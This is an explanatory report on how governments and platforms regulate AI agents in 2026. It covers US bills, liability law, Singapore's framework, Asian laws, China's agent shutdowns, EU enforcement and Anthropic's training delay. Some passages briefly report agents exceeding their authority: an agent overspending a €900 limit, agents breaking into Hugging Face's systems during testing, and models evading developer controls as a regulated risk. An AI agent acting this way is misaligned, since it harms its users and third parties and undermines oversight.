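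Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action by September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senators are negotiating a separate bill but had not published a text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, would let the government block unsafe models, and would override state laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the November elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

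On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that a judge in Washington would decide.

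Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft does look weaker, because it would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them and check their independence. Whether it would make a dangerous model harder to stop depends on whether it would displace powers the government already has.

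Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual audits, so payment alone isn't a good reason to prefer one bill over the other.

Anthropic defended its leaked draft of an AI safety bill as a set of "sensible policies". After the backlash, it promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

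### Who pays when an agent causes harm

None of these measures would help the traveller whose agent spent €970 despite a €900 limit. If the traveller lived in Chicago, contract law would decide whether the booking is binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows a program to form a contract even if no person reviews the transaction. The hotel could not have known about the limit, so the traveller would probably have to pay.

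The model law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. Here the traveller's own agent made the mistake, and the hotel's checkout page probably showed the total. The traveller could try to recover the €70 from the agent's provider, but the provider's terms of service may limit what it owes.

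Companies can also be responsible for what their own software tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but its reasoning fits the general American view of software as a tool.

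Without a contract, someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to prove negligence, meaning that a person or company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. An employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. An agent is not an employee, so the victim has to show that a person made a careless decision, such as giving an experimental agent unrestricted access to a customer database. Many American courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which agents tend to cause.

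The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on intent. A person who orders an agent to break into a company's server has clearly violated it. If an agent breaks in while doing an innocent job, its user probably hasn't violated the law, unless the user knew what was happening and let it continue. On the published facts, OpenAI told its agents to attack a test program, not Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving intent. Victims can sue under the same law, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they would also have trouble proving intent.

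The law is less clear when a user lets an agent log in to the user's own account on a website whose owner forbids agents. Companies have already taken this dispute to court.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has written the fullest guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a four-part set of recommendations for organisations that build agents or use other companies' agents.

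The organisation first decides whether an agent suits the job and limits what the agent can do. It assesses how much harm an error could cause, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions. This approach fits the evidence on agents better than the EU's list of high-risk uses does, because it directly considers an agent's permissions.

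The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and only the access its task requires. An agent acting for an employee shouldn't have more access than that employee. The organisation should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

The second part makes people accountable. The organisation divides responsibilities among its managers, technical teams and users, and settles duties with outside suppliers by contract. It also decides when an agent must stop for approval, such as before a large payment, an irreversible deletion or an unusual action. Because people can come to trust an agent too much, the framework recommends short, understandable approval requests, training for the people who review them and checks on whether their oversight works.

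That last recommendation is especially useful because a company can't tell from a 93% approval rate whether its reviewers are reading the requests. It could insert a few bad requests and count how many the reviewers approve.

The third part covers technical controls. Before launch, developers should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. They should test whole workflows as well as single agents, and repeat the tests because an agent can behave differently each time. The organisation should then release the agent gradually and keep monitoring it, with alerts for suspicious behaviour.

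The fourth part concerns users, who should know what an agent can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents should also get training and keep practising their own skills. A recruiter who no longer reads CVs, for example, would gradually lose the ability to notice when an agent ranks candidates badly.

The framework carries no penalties and does not require companies to undergo inspections. Companies are bound by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, however, and could be fined if an agent leaked customers' passport numbers. If an agent wasted its owner's money, the owner would normally have only a contract dispute to pursue.

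### Britain, Japan and South Korea

British regulators mostly apply existing law to agents. In a January 2026 report, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said that organisations are responsible for how their agents use personal data. The report is guidance, but the underlying law is binding, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since Parliament changed the law in 2025, British employers have had more freedom than EU employers to let software make important decisions on its own. Job applicants rejected this way still have the right to receive an explanation, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

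The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, similarly says in its guidance that a business is responsible for an agent that deals with customers, much as it is for its staff. If a shop's agent misleads customers about refunds, the authority can fine the shop up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. By contrast, the government's 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI is voluntary.

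Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it mainly directs the government to promote and plan for AI. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies. Businesses are expected to cooperate, but the law contains no fines. The ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business* are also voluntary. Companies do have a legal duty to report leaks of personal data, including leaks caused by an agent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does bind companies. Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, a rule that would cover the Lisbon booking agent. Providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in recruitment and loan decisions, must also manage risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. Developers of the most powerful models have separate safety duties. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised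 to wait at least a year before imposing any.

| Country | Guidance | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST's work on agents | State laws on frontier developers, and general law on contracts, negligence and hacking |
| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | Data protection law |
| Britain | Regulators' advice on agents, AI security code | Data protection and consumer law |
| Japan | AI guidelines for business | Data protection law, and an AI law without fines |
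| South Korea | Official guidelines on applying the AI law | AI Basic Act |

Security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have also issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access and plan for unexpected behaviour. Organisations don't have to follow this advice, but a court could consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

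### The argument over guidance

Supporters of guidance emphasise that it can be issued quickly. Singapore published detailed advice on agents in early 2026, while the EU's duties for recruitment agents won't apply until December 2027. Guidance is also easier to correct. If researchers find that approval prompts don't work, an agency can change its advice within months, but amending a law may take years.

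Guidance can also fit different uses better than a binding rule. A rule that required approval for every payment might suit an AI agent that books travel on a €900 budget, but an agent that buys electricity every few seconds would be useless under it. Existing law forbids much of the harm that agents can do, including fraud, discrimination and leaks of personal data, so supporters of guidance see little reason to write a new offence for each technology.

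Critics reply that guidance mostly influences companies that already want to be careful. No inspector checks whether a company has followed it, and a competitor can ignore it to release a product sooner. In SB 53, California's legislature similarly found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

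Existing law also has gaps. Most of it applies only after harm has occurred, and only if the victim can identify who was responsible and prove carelessness or intent. That is harder when several companies helped build or run the agent.

AEI's report favours a middle course, in which the law requires developers to disclose their safety practices without prescribing them in detail. This works best if outsiders can check the disclosures, which is the purpose of the audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act. But these measures concentrate on catastrophic risks from the largest models, so they would do little about a badly configured office agent.

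The case for relying on guidance for AI agents is strongest where the company that takes the risk also bears the loss. A firm has good reason to follow advice on spending caps, because it pays if its agent overspends. It has much less reason to follow advice that would slow its agent down to protect a job applicant, or a stranger whose data the agent might expose, so a binding duty would add the most in those cases.

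## Evidence on whether rules and pledges change what companies do

In July 2026, some of China's largest technology companies shut down features they called agents just as the human-like interaction measures took effect. This is the clearest case so far of AI products changing around the date of a new rule. But most of these features were chat characters, so it is weak evidence about agents that make bookings, send payments or run programs.

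### The July withdrawals in China

ByteDance and Alibaba announced the closures in early July for Doubao and Qwen, two of China's major chatbots. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its chatbot, Yuanbao. The measures took effect on 15 July.

| Service | What closed | Date | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Yuanbao | Agent feature | 30 June | A feature adjustment |
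| Alibaba's Qwen | Human-like and user-made agents, then its other agent services | 10 and 15 July | Upgrade and maintenance |
| NetEase's Miaoshi | The whole companion app | 14 July | A normal business adjustment |
| ByteDance's Doubao | Agent feature | 15 July | "Product function adjustments" |

None of these reasons refers to the measures. The reasons come from company notices and statements reported by Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, by National Business Daily and in Southern Metropolis Daily's *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能* (2026).

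Chen describes the "agents" as chatbots with a name and a fixed personality, such as a tutor, assistant or companion. Yicai's *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能* (2026) likewise distinguishes these user-made characters from agents in the usual sense.

At about the same time, Alibaba was expanding its use of agents that take actions. In June it opened Qwen to other companies' agents and skills, and KFC and China Eastern Airlines were among the first to test services there, according to Wallstreetcn's *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a rule on agents that buy plane tickets.

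Several experts think the rules caused the closures. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and the uncertain risk. The measures cover "continuing emotional interaction", and he thinks companies would rather suspend a service than guess where that begins. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that platforms had too many user-made agents to check each one. This would explain why the platforms also removed study aids and other tools that the measures exempt.

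Others give commercial reasons for the shutdowns. According to an analysis reported by Wallstreetcn, character chats use a lot of computing power and bring in little revenue. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thinks both compliance and weak commercial prospects played a part.

The rules probably determined the timing, while low revenue made the features easy to give up. Cost alone wouldn't explain why four companies closed such services within about two weeks, or why ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where they could still create characters.

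But the measures weren't the only pressure on these companies. In May, Southern Metropolis Daily had published an investigation of companion apps, and regulators were already running a campaign against harmful AI products. Several smaller apps added age or identity checks before or around 15 July. One of them still offered sexualised characters after adding a check.

### What regulators have enforced

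Chinese authorities have acted against many products called agents, but mostly because of their content. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that it had removed more than 14,000 of them, including "one-click undress" and gambling agents on a platform run by the AI company MiniMax. The second phase of a national campaign targets false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to People's Daily Online.

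No Chinese regulator appears to have publicly penalised a company because its agent made an unwanted payment, deleted data or exceeded a user's authorisation. This isn't surprising, since the national policy on agents carries no penalties and the requirements for phones with preinstalled agents are only a month old.

The European Union's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, about a hundred times the maximum under New York's law.

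The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright.

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

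A provider that gives misleading answers to these requests risks a fine. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The AI Office can now ask for details missing from that post. But better information for regulators does not yet show that companies test their agents more safely.

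In September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there was no public sign that it had done any of these things or fined a model provider.

National authorities can't yet enforce the high-risk duties on recruitment agents, because those duties don't begin until December 2027. The authorities may also be unprepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for market supervision.

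California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no penalties under it appear to be public. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. The empty public record could mean that companies had no incidents to report or that they failed to report them.

California is already considering stronger rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). His office announced next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

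New York's law isn't in force yet, and South Korea is still in the period during which it promised not to impose fines.

### When platforms shut out other companies' agents

Platforms also regulate agents, often faster than governments do. A shop or an airline can ban agents in its terms of service, block their traffic, close the accounts of customers who use them, or sue the company behind an agent.

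Amazon took Perplexity to court over an AI tool that shops on Amazon for its users. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon's site.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026,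 *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Rijo overstates the ruling in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. The court ruled only on a temporary ban, and courts in other parts of the country may disagree. A platform may also be able to rely on its contract with the customer, because if the user is the one visiting the site, the user may be breaking its terms. For example, an airline that forbids agents might close the account of the traveller to Lisbon, even if it can't stop the company that made the agent.

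In China, app companies stopped a phone agent without going to court. In December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released a test phone on which ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, could operate other apps by reading and tapping the screen. Within days, users reported trouble logging in to WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. ByteDance then turned off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat and soon restricted its use in banking apps, payment apps and some games.

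These restrictions changed what an agent could do far more directly than any of the government measures above. Keeping an agent out of a banking app can protect users from fraud, but platforms also have commercial reasons to exclude agents, since a customer who shops through one sees fewer advertisements. China's November notice asks app developers for declarations that would at least make decisions to exclude agents more visible.

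### Anthropic's delay

Companies sometimes slow AI development when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

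The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. If its researchers find a better training method in December, they can use it in January and recover some of the lost time.

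A shorter delay could have a larger effect if the company repeats it, because the lost time adds up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this through a period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic hasn't promised to continue the experiment that long.

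The delay's value also depends on whether the safety work succeeds. The benefit could be much greater than a three-day postponement suggests if Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a model, but it will be very small if the work fails. Outsiders can't judge this yet, because the delay isn't over and most of the work is internal.

Another of Anthropic's pledges has already led to action that outsiders can help check. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

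Amodei hopes that competitors will copy practices like these. He says rivals became more interested in Anthropic's safety practices after job candidates who chose Anthropic told them those practices were the reason. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's influence. He also wants legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, which would apply even to companies that don't adopt these measures voluntarily.

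### Why the effects are hard to measure

Most of these measures are less than a year old, and some of the most important haven't taken effect. A company may need months to redesign an agent, so a lack of visible change by December doesn't show that a rule has failed. Companies may also change a product before a rule takes effect, as Tencent did, so simply comparing products before and after that date can be misleading.

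Researchers rarely have a good comparison group. China's measures applied to all human-like interaction services on the same day, so no similar Chinese services were left exempt. Comparing countries is difficult too, because a company may sell the same agent everywhere. If an EU rule led OpenAI to add a safeguard worldwide, comparing American and European users would wrongly suggest that the rule had no effect.

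Most companies in the AI Agent Index publish no results from internal safety tests, so a law could make them test more without anyone outside noticing. A law that requires disclosure could instead make a company look safer when it has only published tests it was already running.

China's phone rules allow a better study because they cover preinstalled agents but not those that users install themselves. Researchers could test both kinds before and after the rules take effect. Suppose the share that ask before paying rises from 40% to 90% among preinstalled agents and from 40% to 60% among the others. The smaller rise suggests that preinstalled agents would have improved by 20 points anyway, so the rules may have caused the other 30. If manufacturers use the same software for both kinds, this comparison would understate the effect.
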